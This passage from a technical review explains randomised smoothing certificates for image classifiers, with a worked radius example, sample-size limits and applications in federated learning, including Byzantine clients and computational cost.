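Unlike these theorems, a certificate gives a guarantee about a particular image. Randomised smoothing is the most widely used way of obtaining one for large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). It adds noise to the image, whereas the smoothing that Ding and colleagues recommend adds noise to the model's parameters and does not provide a certificate.

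Take any classifier $f$. The smoothed classifier adds random normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the image, asks $f$ for its answer, and repeats this many times. It then returns the most common answer. If $f$ gives this answer with a probability of at least $p_A$, and every other answer with a probability of at most $p_B$, then no change to the image with an L2 norm below

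$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Suppose $\sigma = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and $f$ answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for the other 10%. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1) = -1.28$, so

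$$R = 0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$$

A change of this size shifts the noisy copies by 1.28 standard deviations. In the worst case, that lowers the share of "cat" answers from 90% to 50%, so "cat" remains the most common answer for any smaller change.

The certified radius uses the L2 norm, so it is not comparable with the $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 used in most experiments. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 = 1.74$, more than five times the radius of 0.32 in the example. If every value changes by the same amount, that radius covers changes of only about 1.5/255 per value.

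Greater certainty about the answer increases the radius only up to a limit, because the probabilities are estimated from a finite sample. With 100,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% chance of error, even a unanimous vote shows only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$, or 0.95 in the example. A radius of 1.74 would require a $\sigma$ of at least 0.46, nearly half the range from black to white, and most classifiers lose a lot of accuracy on images that noisy.

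This method suits federated learning well. The proof holds for any classifier, however it was trained, so label skew, client drift and local epochs cannot invalidate a certificate. They affect only how well $f$ recognises noisy images, and therefore how many images can be certified. The simplest way to train $f$ is for each client to add noise to its own images and otherwise follow FedAvg. This needs no PGD steps, so each client does about as much computation as in ordinary training.

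Zhang, Li and colleagues left certified defence to future work and pointed to *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2021), in which clients train on adversarial examples made against the smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier's gradient is an average over random noise, so each client has to estimate it from samples. Chen, Kailkhura and colleagues found that using one sample instead of the usual several made training two to three times as fast, with no noticeable loss of certified robustness. Their federated models were about as robust as centrally trained ones.

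In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues tested whether clients gain certified robustness by training together. Models trained with FedAvg were both more accurate and more certifiably robust than models that clients trained alone. Personalising the shared model for each client could bring further gains, but when the researchers mixed local and global models, robustness fell as the local part moved away from the global one. In pFedDef, by contrast, distance between models protected clients from each other. The two results are compatible because a certificate assumes an attacker who knows everything about the model, so hiding the model cannot improve the certificate.

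A Byzantine client can make a robustness certificate useless, though not false. The certificate guarantees only that the model's prediction stays the same within a given radius of the input, so the prediction can still be wrong. A sabotaged model that labels every image a ship would have the largest possible certified radius on every image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions, but measuring it requires labelled images that the client has not influenced.

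Certificates are also slow to compute. If a phone needs 5 milliseconds to classify an image, classifying 100,000 noisy copies takes more than eight minutes. Prediction without a certificate needs perhaps a hundred copies. That is still a hundred times the work of an ordinary classifier, and the client has to do it for every image it classifies after training.
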